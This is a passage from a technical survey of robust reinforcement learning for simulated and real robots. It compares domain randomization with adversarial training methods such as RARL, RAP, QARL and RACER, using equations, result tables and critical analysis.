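The tests described so far changed only parameters that had varied in training. Kuang and colleagues trained one set of SAC policies with randomized mass and another with randomized friction, then changed the other parameter at test time. The policies performed poorly, though they tolerated changes in the parameter that had varied during training. A SAC variant with a gradient penalty, trained without randomizing either parameter, tolerated changes in both. These results fit the mechanisms described earlier, since training with varied friction rewards a policy for keeping a margin against slipping but not for softening corrections that would overshoot on a lighter body.

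Training sometimes also protects a policy against changes in parameters that were not varied. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained an EPOpt policy with varied friction, joint damping and joint inertia while holding the Hopper's torso mass at 6. The policy still worked over a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass was also varied. Joint inertia, like mass, affects how strongly the body responds to a torque, so varying it may have partly prepared the policy for changes in mass. Kuang and colleagues varied only one parameter at a time, which made such overlap less likely.

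Vinitsky and colleagues tested a milder departure from the training list. They multiplied the friction of all body parts by the same number during training, then gave different parts different frictions in the final tests. Domain randomization raised the Hopper's average return in these tests from 472 to 1,636 and the Ant's from 2,908 to 3,613. It lowered the return of HalfCheetah, which had already done badly on its own training range, from 5,592 to 3,656.

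Data from the real robot can correct a badly chosen range. In an optional second stage, EPOpt compares observed movements with the predictions of many simulators, gives more weight to those that predicted well, and retrains the policy using the new weights. In a simulated test where the Hopper's true mass and friction were far from the initial guess, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, while TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 to learn from scratch. But the update can only shift weight among values of the listed parameters. If something else changed, the update will settle on the mass and friction that best reproduce the effects of that change.

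### Lists in current robotics

Despite these limits, engineers rely heavily on listed ranges because they usually know a lot about what will vary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained two humanoid robots with a fast version of SAC, among other algorithms. It randomized mass, friction, the delay before actions take effect, the gains of the joint controllers and, for one robot, the centre of mass. It also pushed the robots at random. *FastDSAC* (2026), another variant of SAC, used a similar list to train a humanoid. Without further training, the real robot walked and performed a routine of squatting and carrying. Its developers credit both the randomization and their algorithm.

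Unlike those two robot results, *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) includes a test of training without randomization. With all randomization and noise removed, the policy stayed upright in simulation about as often as the randomized ones, but on the real bicycle it vibrated strongly and fell immediately. The test removed sensor noise along with the varied physics, so the lack of either could have caused the failure. *HERO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to grasp objects, traced a similar problem to a single parameter, the mass of the hands. Unless training varied it, the hands oscillated rapidly and missed their targets.

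A longer list or wider ranges can reduce performance. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained racing drones and flew them at up to 10 metres per second. Some randomization made the policies more robust on the real aircraft, but too much made them slower. A single policy for two sizes of drone was slightly worse on each than a policy tuned to that size, though it transferred between the two sizes much better.

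Engineers also revise their lists after a robot fails. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to move like people, produced overly stiff ankle movements when the team first ran its policy on a real Unitree G1 robot. The team then added rough terrain to the list by giving the simulated ground random height offsets every 10 centimetres.

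## Training against an adversary that pushes the robot

Training over listed ranges requires knowing which physical properties may change. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator and the real world might differ, so they trained the robot's policy against an adversary, a second learned policy that pushes the robot. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), keeps the simulator's masses and friction coefficients fixed. They expected a policy that can withstand well-chosen pushes to withstand changed physics too.

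### A game between two policies

At each step, both policies observe the state s. The robot's policy π chooses a motor action a, the adversary ν chooses a force w, and the simulator computes the next state from s, a and w. The robot's policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game:

max over π of (min over ν of E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …])

RARL approximates a solution by training the two players in turn. It first holds the adversary fixed, runs episodes with both policies active, and updates π with TRPO for several rounds. Then it holds π fixed and trains the adversary in the same way. Pinto and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times on most tasks. Later versions use other learning algorithms, such as PPO, but keep the same kind of game.

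Retraining the adversary matters because a policy could otherwise learn to counter only one fixed pattern of pushes. A learned adversary also concentrates on situations where the robot is easy to destabilize. Pinto and colleagues found that the adversary for an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart was still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of the cart's motion, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have restored the balance by slowing down.

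The designer decides where the adversary may push and sets a maximum force. With a maximum of zero, RARL is ordinary training. Raising the maximum has an effect similar to lowering q in EPOpt, because training then concentrates on episodes with lower returns. If the maximum is too high, the robot fails whatever it does and the policy learns nothing useful.

The table lists the forces allowed on each robot and the return of the best policy from each method under nominal physics. The Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid.

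| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Ant | All four feet | 5,299 | 5,482 |

The best policies from RARL and TRPO perform similarly, but results also depend on the random seed, so Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different seeds. When tested without any disturbance, RARL had a higher mean return than TRPO on the Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and its returns on the Hopper varied much less between runs.

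### Tests with changed mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues then took policies trained on nominal physics and tested them with other masses. They varied the mass of HalfCheetah's torso from 3 to 8 kilograms (nominally 6.36) and the pendulum's mass up to 250 (nominally 4.89). They left out the Swimmer and the Ant because changes in mass had little effect on the policies for those two. The published curves show that the RARL policies kept clearly higher returns than the TRPO policies as the mass changed. In separate friction tests, TRPO's return fell significantly when the friction coefficient differed from its training value, while RARL's was more resilient.

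A third test changed torso mass and friction together. HalfCheetah's friction coefficient ranged from about 0.2 to 0.65, and Hopper's from about 0.7 to 1.15. RARL earned more reward for most combinations on both robots.

These results support the method, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from robustness. RARL's mean return was already higher under nominal physics, so part of its lead under changed physics may come from more reliable training. Pinto and colleagues also reported no comparison with training against random pushes of the same strength, which would have shown whether the adversary needed to learn.

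In a later benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, RARL had a better worst-case return than plain TD3. Its worst-case return was also better than that of domain randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but worse on the other tasks. Tanabe and colleagues included a method called RARL in their experiments with M2TD3, but they let its adversary choose physical parameters instead of forces, so its scores are weak evidence about training against pushes.

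### When a push can stand in for a change in physics

RARL is based on the idea from robust control theory that an error in a model of a robot acts like an extra force on the robot. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force on the foot that opposes its motion.

For mass, Newton's second law gives the size of the force. Suppose a body of mass m gains an extra mass dm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the robot's leg pushes the body upward with force F. Its upward acceleration z̈ satisfies

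(m + dm)z̈ = F − (m + dm)g

Moving the terms with dm to the right gives

mz̈ = F − mg − dm(g + z̈)

A downward force of dm(g + z̈) would therefore make the original body move in exactly the same way. When the body stands still, this force is 9.8·dm newtons, so an adversary limited to 5 newtons can imitate about half a kilogram of extra mass. When the body accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, as it might during a jump, the force doubles and the same adversary can imitate only a quarter of a kilogram. In free flight the force is zero, because heavy and light bodies fall equally fast.

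By the same calculation, imitating a HalfCheetah torso of 3 kilograms instead of 6.36 would take an upward force of about 33 newtons at rest. The paper does not list the force limits that Pinto and colleagues used. In the code that Pinto released, the user sets the maximum force, and the example for the inverted pendulum uses 6. At rest, 6 newtons corresponds to about 0.6 kilograms, a tiny part of the range of pole masses, which extends to 250 kilograms. If the experiments used a similar limit, the adversary cannot have given the policy practice with poles close to the heaviest in that range.

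Where the force acts also matters. The Hopper's adversary pushes only the foot, whereas the mass test changes the mass of the torso. Holding up a heavier torso takes more torque at the knee and hip. Pushing down on a foot that is already on the floor adds no load to the leg joints, because the floor bears the force. The adversary therefore cannot reproduce the effect of a heavier torso while the Hopper is standing or pushing off.

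The adversary can imitate a smoother floor by pushing the foot upward. A foot slips when the sideways force exceeds μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the downward force, so an upward push that cancels a fifth of N has the same effect on slipping as lowering μ by a fifth. Pinto and colleagues found that the trained adversary lifted the foot against gravity while the Hopper was on the ground, which reduced friction, and pushed horizontally against the motion while the Hopper was in the air.

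The Hopper nevertheless became more robust to changes in torso mass, so an adversary can help even when its forces don't exactly imitate the change. Pushes throw the robot into unusual postures, and practice at recovering from them could help whatever caused them. But an adversary gives a policy direct practice only with changes that its forces can reproduce. Whether this practice carries over to other changes is hard to predict and has to be tested.

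### Disturbing the motors instead

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided choosing points on the body by letting the adversary act through the robot's own motors. They proposed two versions. In the replacement version, the adversary's action ā replaces the policy's action a with probability α at each step. In the mixing version, the motors always execute a blend of the two:

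executed action = (1 − α)a + αā

Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with sudden events, such as a shove, and mixing with a steady interfering force, such as extra weight. One number, α, sets the adversary's strength and so defines the uncertainty set.

The range of masses a mixing adversary can imitate depends on how hard the policy is braking. In the braking example, a cart that receives a fraction f of the intended force moves as if its mass were 1/f times as large. With α = 0.1 and actions between −1 and 1, if the policy outputs full force, a = 1, the motors execute between 0.8 and 1, which corresponds to a mass between 1 and 1.25 times the original. The adversary therefore cannot imitate a lighter cart at full force, although a lighter cart was the one that overshot. If the policy outputs a = 0.2, the motors execute between 0.08 and 0.28, and the imitated mass is between 0.71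 and 2.5 times the original.

Acting through the motors also limits which changes in motion the adversary can cause. The Hopper has three motors, but six velocities describe its motion, so an adversary that chooses three torques generally cannot produce the change in all six velocities that a slipping foot would cause.

The two versions have different solutions. Suppose the reward is the square of the executed action and α = 0.5. In the mixing version, if the policy always plays a = 1, the adversary can play −1, which makes the executed action and the reward zero. The adversary can cancel any other fixed action in the same way. A policy that plays 1 or −1 with equal probability earns at least 0.25 on average, since the adversary must choose ā without knowing which action the policy will play. In the replacement version, always playing 1 earns at least 0.5 on average, because the policy's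 own action is executed half the time, and randomness brings no advantage. Tessler and colleagues proved that the replacement version always has a deterministic optimal policy and that the mixing version sometimes does not. They also proved that an exact algorithm for the replacement version converges to the game's equilibrium, but the proof does not hold for the neural networks used in their experiments.

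For these experiments they modified DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3. They first tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and several training schedules on the Hopper, then tested the policies without an adversary at masses not used in training. The replacement version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The mixing version was often competitive, but its performance showed no clear relation to α and could change drastically with slight changes in the settings. Because the mass tests guided the choice of settings, the Hopper results do not show how well the method would work if nobody had foreseen a change in mass.

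Tessler and colleagues then applied the chosen settings, with α = 0.1, to other MuJoCo robots. In most tasks both versions outperformed plain DDPG, whether or not random actions sometimes replaced the policy's. But the replacement version did worse than plain DDPG on the inverted pendulum. The settings may have suited the Hopper better, or an adversary that chooses the action a tenth of the time may be too strong for a task in which one bad action can drop the pole.

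To test where the benefit comes from, Tessler and colleagues let the robot collect its experience undisturbed and used the adversary only when updating the networks. The mixing version kept most of its improvement, so an adversary can sometimes help without interfering with the robot's movements. The replacement version needed the disturbed experience as well.

In the later benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, the mixing version had a lower worst-case return than plain TD3 on all five tasks and a lower average return on four. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that action-robust training cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

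### When the updates destabilise the robot

Even with a reasonable force limit, alternating updates can fail. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. Engineers have long known how to solve such problems exactly, so a failure here points to the learning procedure. One of their examples has a single state variable x, which the policy should keep near zero:

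x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The policy plays u = −Kx and the adversary plays w = −Lx, where K and L are the numbers they learn. Substituting these gives

x′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)x

As with the braking cart, x shrinks to zero only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The policy minimises the sum over time of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for large actions and replaces a force limit.

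Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no adversary. The factor is 0.63, so the policy is stable. As the adversary learns, L increases, and once it passes about 2.47 the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. The penalty does not prevent this, because at L = 2.47 each step still has a cost of about 9.5x², so the adversary can make the total cost arbitrarily large. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary's updates led directly into the unstable region.

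The equilibrium policy has K = −5.50. To destabilise the system against it, the adversary would need L above 5.15, where its penalty exceeds its gain. A starting policy therefore has to be stable against the adversary's best response, which is a stronger condition than being stable without an adversary.

A starting policy that meets this condition can still fail if each player trains for too long before the other responds. Zhang and colleagues started with K = −6.6 and let the adversary train until it reached its best response, L = −2.56. They then held L fixed and trained the policy, which became unstable. The adversary's penalty is subtracted from the policy's cost and, with L fixed, grows with x, so the policy can lower its total cost by letting x grow.

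Zhang and colleagues also found a procedure and proved that it keeps the policy stable throughout and converges to the equilibrium. It starts from a policy that meets the stronger condition, makes small changes to the policy one at a time, and recomputes the adversary's best response after each change. The proof applies to linear systems, and the starting condition is hard to check for a neural network that controls a walking robot.

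### Why one adversary is not enough

Training can also converge and still leave the policy vulnerable. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north with a force of 1, the robot learns to push north with a force of 1. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and veers off course. If the wind comes from the south, the wind and the robot's push combine into a northward force of 2.

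Making the adversary random doesn't solve the problem. Adversaries in continuous control usually draw each action from a Gaussian, independently at every step. If the Gaussian is narrow, the wind is almost constant and the robot can compensate for it as before. If it is wide, gusts from opposite sides largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1, the average wind over 100 steps is typically only about 0.1. Neither adversary can prepare the robot for a strong wind that blows from one unknown side for the whole episode. A change in mass or friction also lasts the whole episode.

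Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the policy against several adversaries. Their method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), starts with n adversaries whose networks have different random weights. At the start of each episode, it picks one at random to act for the whole episode. PPO then updates the policy on all the episodes and each adversary only on the episodes in which it acted. If the policy becomes good at countering wind from the north, an adversary can gain more by blowing from the south, so the adversaries tend to become different even though the objective doesn't reward them for it.

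The adversaries add their actions to the policy's, much as in the mixing version of Tessler and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues separately limit each adversary action to between −0.25 and 0.25 and the policy's to between −1 and 1, so the motors can receive up to 1.25. If they had limited the sum to 1 instead, a policy that always used full force could have cancelled an adversary pushing in the same direction.

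Swapping adversaries between training runs tested whether the policies had learned to handle only their own opponents. Policies trained against a single adversary earned high returns against it but very low returns against adversaries from other runs. The returns recorded during training did not show this weakness. Policies trained against three adversaries did well against almost all the adversaries from other runs. However, the adversaries in the three-adversary runs might have been weaker, so tests with changed physics are also needed.

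### Populations under changed physics

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the same two tests in which domain randomization had helped the Hopper and harmed HalfCheetah. The first varies torso mass and overall friction. For the Hopper, both multipliers range from 0.7 to 1.3. For HalfCheetah and the Ant, the mass multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction multiplier from 0.1 to 0.9. The second is a set of eight held-out tests per robot, in which some surfaces get the highest friction in the range and the rest get the lowest. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

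| Training | Hopper, ranges | Hopper, held-out | HalfCheetah, ranges | HalfCheetah, held-out | Ant, ranges | Ant, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,182 | 472 | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
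| Domain randomization | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference over the mass and friction ranges, though it nearly doubled the Hopper's held-out return. Pinto and colleagues, by contrast, reported improvements. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries worked better because their designers had carefully chosen where they would push the robot. If so, RARL's success depended partly on knowledge of the robot.

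Training against three or five adversaries worked much better than training against one on the Hopper and moderately better on HalfCheetah, but the number hardly mattered on the Ant. Domain randomization was still best on the Hopper and the Ant, but it had trained on the same ranges used in the first test. Training against several adversaries never included changed mass or friction, but the researchers used the first test to choose learning rates and other settings, so the method still relied partly on a list of expected changes.

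In the Hopper's held-out tests, training with three adversaries and domain randomization had nearly the same average return, 1,598 and 1,636, but the results with three adversaries varied much more. Their return was between 2,080 and 2,240 in five of the eight tests and about 600 in the other three. Domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight, so someone who needed a robot to work on every floor would have had good reason to choose it.

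The three failures may have a common cause. Two are tests with a high-friction foot. The results tables list the last two tests in reverse order, and if their labels were accidentally switched, the three failures would be exactly the three tests with a high-friction foot. That would make sense, because an adversary that acts through the motors cannot make a foot grip the floor more firmly. Vinitsky and colleagues say that such adversaries can represent only a restricted class of dynamics, which may not include the changes in their tests. They suggest letting future adversaries alter the dynamics directly.

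The Hopper's held-out return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined, in experiments with as many as eleven. Every run used the same total amount of experience, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. This may explain the decline, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test that. They also don't know why populations help. Several adversaries together may approximate the random choice of a persistent wind, which one Gaussian adversary cannot make, or a larger group may be more likely to include one strong opponent.

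### Attacks by newly trained adversaries

RAP trains on the average over all its adversaries, including those that barely lower the policy's return. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, proposed averaging over only the k adversaries against which the policy does worst, much as EPOpt uses the worst tenth of its simulators. In each iteration, their method, ROLAH, estimates the policy's return against every adversary, updates the k adversaries that give the lowest returns, and then trains the policy against the k that give the lowest returns after the update. As in RARL, the adversaries apply forces to chosen points on the robot's body.

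In a harsher test than the swaps, Dong and colleagues froze each finished policy, trained new adversaries to defeat it, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table shows normalized returns, first without disturbance and then under attack.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.36 |
| RARL | 0.79 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.19 | 0.84 → 0.34 |
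| RAP | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| ROLAH | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.68 |

RARL gave little protection on HalfCheetah and none on the Walker, even though its policies had trained against the same kind of force. This agrees with the swap tests, in which a policy trained against one adversary failed against others. RAP helped on the Hopper but halved the undisturbed return on the Walker. ROLAH did best under attack on all three robots. Results on the Walker varied widely, where ROLAH's undisturbed return averaged 0.84 with a reported spread of 0.44.

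These attacks measure resistance to pushes, which every adversarial method in the table uses in training. Dong and colleagues also changed mass and friction together. ROLAH clearly outperformed the other methods on the Hopper and HalfCheetah, and its return fell more slowly as the physics moved away from the training values. Its advantage was less clear on the Walker, although it had a large lead there under attack. A policy's resistance to the strongest available pushes therefore does not reliably predict how well it will handle a different mass or friction.

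## Soft actor-critic agents trained against a learned opponent

Soft actor-critic (SAC) can train both agents in an adversarial game, one that controls the robot's motors and one that applies forces to the robot's body in the simulator. As in RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trained SAC agents this way, starting with a nearly random adversary and making it less random over time. Wu and colleagues later built on their method.

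An adversary makes SAC's reuse of old experience less reliable, because a stored next state s′ also depends on the force the adversary applied, and the adversary's policy keeps changing. In the experiments of Reddi and colleagues, each agent's replay buffer holds a million steps but the agent collects only about 500,000, so the robot's critics are still learning from encounters with the earliest versions of the adversary when training ends.

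### Two methods from 2020

Ren, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, gave SAC an adversary and a critic that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. This let them train a risk-averse policy against a risk-seeking adversary. They applied the method to autonomous vehicles at intersections and report that it greatly improved performance in environments that differed from the training environment.

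Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, studied how adversarial training gets stuck. In one of their examples, one player chooses x to maximise f(x,y) = x²y² − xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The derivatives are

∂f/∂x = y(2xy − 1) and ∂f/∂y = x(2xy − 1)

Both partial derivatives are zero on the curve xy = 0.5, so gradient updates stop there. But f is −0.25 on this curve, and the maximising player could get 0 by choosing x = 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to every update of both players' weights and prove that this moves training off the curve on average.

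They tested the idea with DDPG and the mixing adversary of Tessler and colleagues, which blends its own action into the robot's. Policies trained with noisy updates did better at unfamiliar masses and frictions than those trained with ordinary gradients. They also did well on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had reported poor results. But DDPG with noisy updates and no adversary was also competitive, so the noise may account for much of the benefit.

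### An adversary that starts out nearly random

Reddi and colleagues make the game easier at the start by controlling the adversary's entropy. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), looks for

max over π of (min over ν of [J(π,ν) + βH(π) − αH(ν)])

where π is the robot's policy, ν is the adversary, H is entropy, and α and β are temperatures. The minus sign means that the adversary, which minimises the expression, gains from being random. Its best choice is to apply a force w with probability proportional to exp(−Q(s,w)/α), where Q(s,w) is the robot's expected return after that force. Game theorists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium. It describes players who usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

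The adversary pushes at random when α is very high and always chooses the most harmful push as α approaches zero, as in RARL. In the experiments, α starts at about 0.05 and should fall to about 0.001. If one push would lower the robot's return by 0.1 more than another, the adversary is about seven times as likely to choose the more harmful push at α = 0.05, and practically never chooses the milder one at α = 0.001. So the early adversary is close to random only when the choice of a single push makes little difference to the return.

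QARL lowers α automatically by drawing each α from a probability distribution and moving that distribution towards the final low values after every round of training. Each move is limited in size and must keep the robot's estimated return above a threshold. The threshold is low. For the Hopper it is 5, in episodes of 500 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so it rules out only complete failure.

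Reddi and colleagues trained policies on 15 tasks with ten seeds, then tested them without an adversary under changed properties such as mass and friction. In these tests, QARL scored 48.7 per cent higher than plain SAC, compared with 20.0 per cent higher for a SAC version of Kamalaruban and colleagues' method and 10.1 per cent higher for RARL.

Agents trained with the same automatic schedule applied to the adversary's maximum force, instead of its temperature, scored 3.3 per cent below plain SAC, so gradually increasing the difficulty was not enough by itself. One difference is that a high-temperature adversary can use its full force from the beginning, whereas a force-limited one starts with almost none.

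In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The RARL policy failed, but the QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. It could still reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training.

### Discouraging pushes that end in a fall

Wu and colleagues found that an adversary can still waste much of the robot's training. In Walker-Run, where a two-legged robot has to run, the robot's torso was low or tilted and it had almost no forward speed in many of the states visited during standard adversarial training. A robot that spends its time on the ground gets little practice at running or recovering from a stumble.

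Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward. It first measures how close the robot is to failure:

R(s) = β₁R₁(s₁) + β₂R₂(s₂) + …

Each Rᵢ measures how far one quantity is past a threshold, and the weights βᵢ are learned. For the walker, the threshold for torso height is 1.2 metres, so a height of 0.9 gives max(0, 1.2 − 0.9) = 0.3. The adversary's reward is then

r_adversary = −(r + R(s))

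where r is the robot's reward. The adversary still gains when the robot does badly, but it loses reward when the robot is low or tilted. With large enough weights, it does better by slowing an upright robot than by knocking it over.

This makes the game no longer zero-sum, so the robot doesn't train against the worst available pushes. In a comparison on Walker-Run, discouraging attacks in risky states led to higher and less variable returns than ignoring risk. Encouraging attacks in those states made training very unstable.

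Setting the thresholds requires knowledge of how each robot fails, and crossing one does not always mean the robot is in danger. The walker also counts as at risk when its speed exceeds 2 metres per second, but the reward in Walker-Run keeps increasing up to 8 metres per second. A walker that runs well is therefore always above the speed threshold, and the adversary can reduce R(s) by slowing it down, which the adversary's original reward already encouraged.

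### When the two critics disagree

RACER's other change is meant to stop SAC's two critics from drifting apart under attack. SAC uses the smaller of their estimates, which becomes too low when they drift apart. If the true value is 50 and the critics estimate 60 and 40, for example, SAC uses 40, and the error passes into later targets.

Wu and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement to the critics' loss:

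L = (Q₁ − y)² + (Q₂ − y)² + λ(Q₁ − Q₂)² / (4(S + δ))

averaged over a batch. Here y is the usual target, S is the average size of the critics' estimates, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The adversary's critics get the same penalty. RACER still uses the smaller estimate in its targets.

With λ = 10⁻⁴, the value used in the main experiments, the penalty is tiny. If the critics estimate 60 and 40 and the target is 50, the two squared errors add up to 200, while the penalty is λ × 400/200 = 0.0002. Training both critics towards the same target already pulls them together about a million times as strongly. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the published formula, the penalty seems unlikely to change training noticeably.

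Wu and colleagues show that RACER's critics disagree less than QARL's, but RACER also discourages the adversary from causing falls, which may make returns easier to estimate. They tested each change separately and found that both helped, the critic penalty mainly by making training more stable.

Results vary erratically with λ. The table gives average returns across grids of changed physical properties, such as mass, friction and joint damping.

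| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (QARL) | 213.6 | 93.0 | 232.9 | 295.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 238.5 | 67.0 | 231.9 | 293.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 263.5 | 131.8 | 240.8 | 301.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 205.2 | 88.1 | 220.6 | 285.5 |
| 10⁻² | 216.2 | 122.0 | 240.2 | 298.0 |

Scores are higher at λ = 10⁻⁴ than without the penalty, lower at 10⁻³ on all four tasks, and higher again at 10⁻². A penalty that worked as intended would probably produce a smoother pattern. Random differences between training runs could explain these results, and choosing the best λ on the same tasks makes RACER's advantage look larger than it probably is.

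### How large RACER's gains are

Wu and colleagues also froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five seeds. The SAC policies faced no adversary.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, not attacked | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
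| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the evidence that it is better is weak. On Walker-Run, it leads QARL by 46 points, which is about the standard deviation of either method. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 15 per cent of the time with five seeds each. On Hopper-Stand, the standard deviation is as large as RACER's average, so some runs went well and others almost completely failed. Its 45-point lead there could easily be chance. RACER's lead on all four tasks is more encouraging than any single result.

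QARL's advantage over RARL is also less clear here than in Reddi and colleagues' experiments. RARL had the higher average on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand.

Wu and colleagues did not attack the SAC policies because SAC has no adversary of its own. But one can train an adversary against any frozen policy, as Dong and colleagues did with policies trained without an adversary. Without this test, we can't tell from the table how much adversarial training protects against attack. On Walker-Run, RACER scored higher under attack than SAC did when not attacked, so at least part of RACER's lead may come from learning the task better.

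On Cartpole-Balance, where the highest possible score is 500, the new adversaries had almost no effect, but QARL scored only 295.1 and RACER 301.5 on the grid of changed physics. Wu and colleagues limited the cartpole adversary to a force of 0.005 to keep it from ruining training, and resistance to such weak pushes is weak evidence of how a policy will handle a different mass.

### Choosing how strong the adversary should be

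QARL and RACER change how the adversary behaves, but the designer must still choose its maximum force. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) showed why this choice is difficult in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*. They used the mixing adversary, where ε is the adversary's share of the action that the motors execute. Hopper and HalfCheetah policies trained at ε = 0.2 did much worse under nominal physics than policies trained without an adversary. Policies trained at ε = 0.01 kept their original performance, but in most tests with changed physics, those trained at ε = 0.2 did better relative to nominal performance.

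A2P-SAC adjusts ε during training by comparing the current distance between the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā with a running average of earlier distances. In the published equations, ε rises when the distance is below this average and falls when it is above. In the accompanying explanation, however, ε falls when the actions are close. The equations make more sense, because the change in the executed action is ε(ā − a), and raising ε when the distance shrinks keeps the size of that change steadier. In both versions, the rule measures differences in torque, not their effects. A small difference may be harmless in mid-stride but cause a fall when the robot is off balance.

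The critics in A2P-SAC evaluate the mixed action that the motors execute, so a stored transition remains valid when the adversary changes, unlike in QARL.

Liu and colleagues trained policies for the Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with five seeds and tested them on 121 combinations of mass and friction for each robot. A2P-SAC did better overall than plain SAC and SAC with a fixed ε, and it also beat a version that chose ε at random.

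Another experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it less certain that the adaptive rule is responsible. The parameter β sets how much weight the running average gives to the past. At β = 1, the published equations leave the average at its starting value of zero, so every distance is above average and ε can only fall. Once ε reaches zero, the adversary has no effect. Yet this setting scored 2,972 on the undisturbed Hopper, against 3,043 for the best setting, β = 0.5. With disturbed observations, β = 1 scored 2,566 and β = 0.5 scored 2,621, with standard deviations of about 800. They did not report the same comparison for changed masses.

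In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) base the adversary's strength on what the robot could still achieve under attack. In their example, a robot in open space can recover from a strong disturbance, but on a narrow bridge the same disturbance could make crossing impossible however long the robot trained. The attack should therefore be weaker on the bridge if the robot has to cross it.

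They require that a policy adapted to the attack could still achieve

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + κ(Q_nominal − Q_worst)

for every state and action. Q_nominal is the best return without an attack, Q_worst is the best return under the most harmful attack in the uncertainty set, and κ is a fraction chosen in advance. If these returns are 100 and 20 and κ = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach.

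κ also affects when a robot should take a safer route. Roughly, the route's gain in the worst case must exceed κ/(1 − κ) times its loss under nominal conditions. At κ = 0.6, a route that scores 10 points lower under nominal conditions must score more than 15 points higher in the worst case. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack removes all reward on every route, no route is safer than another, and the policy that was best without attacks remains best.

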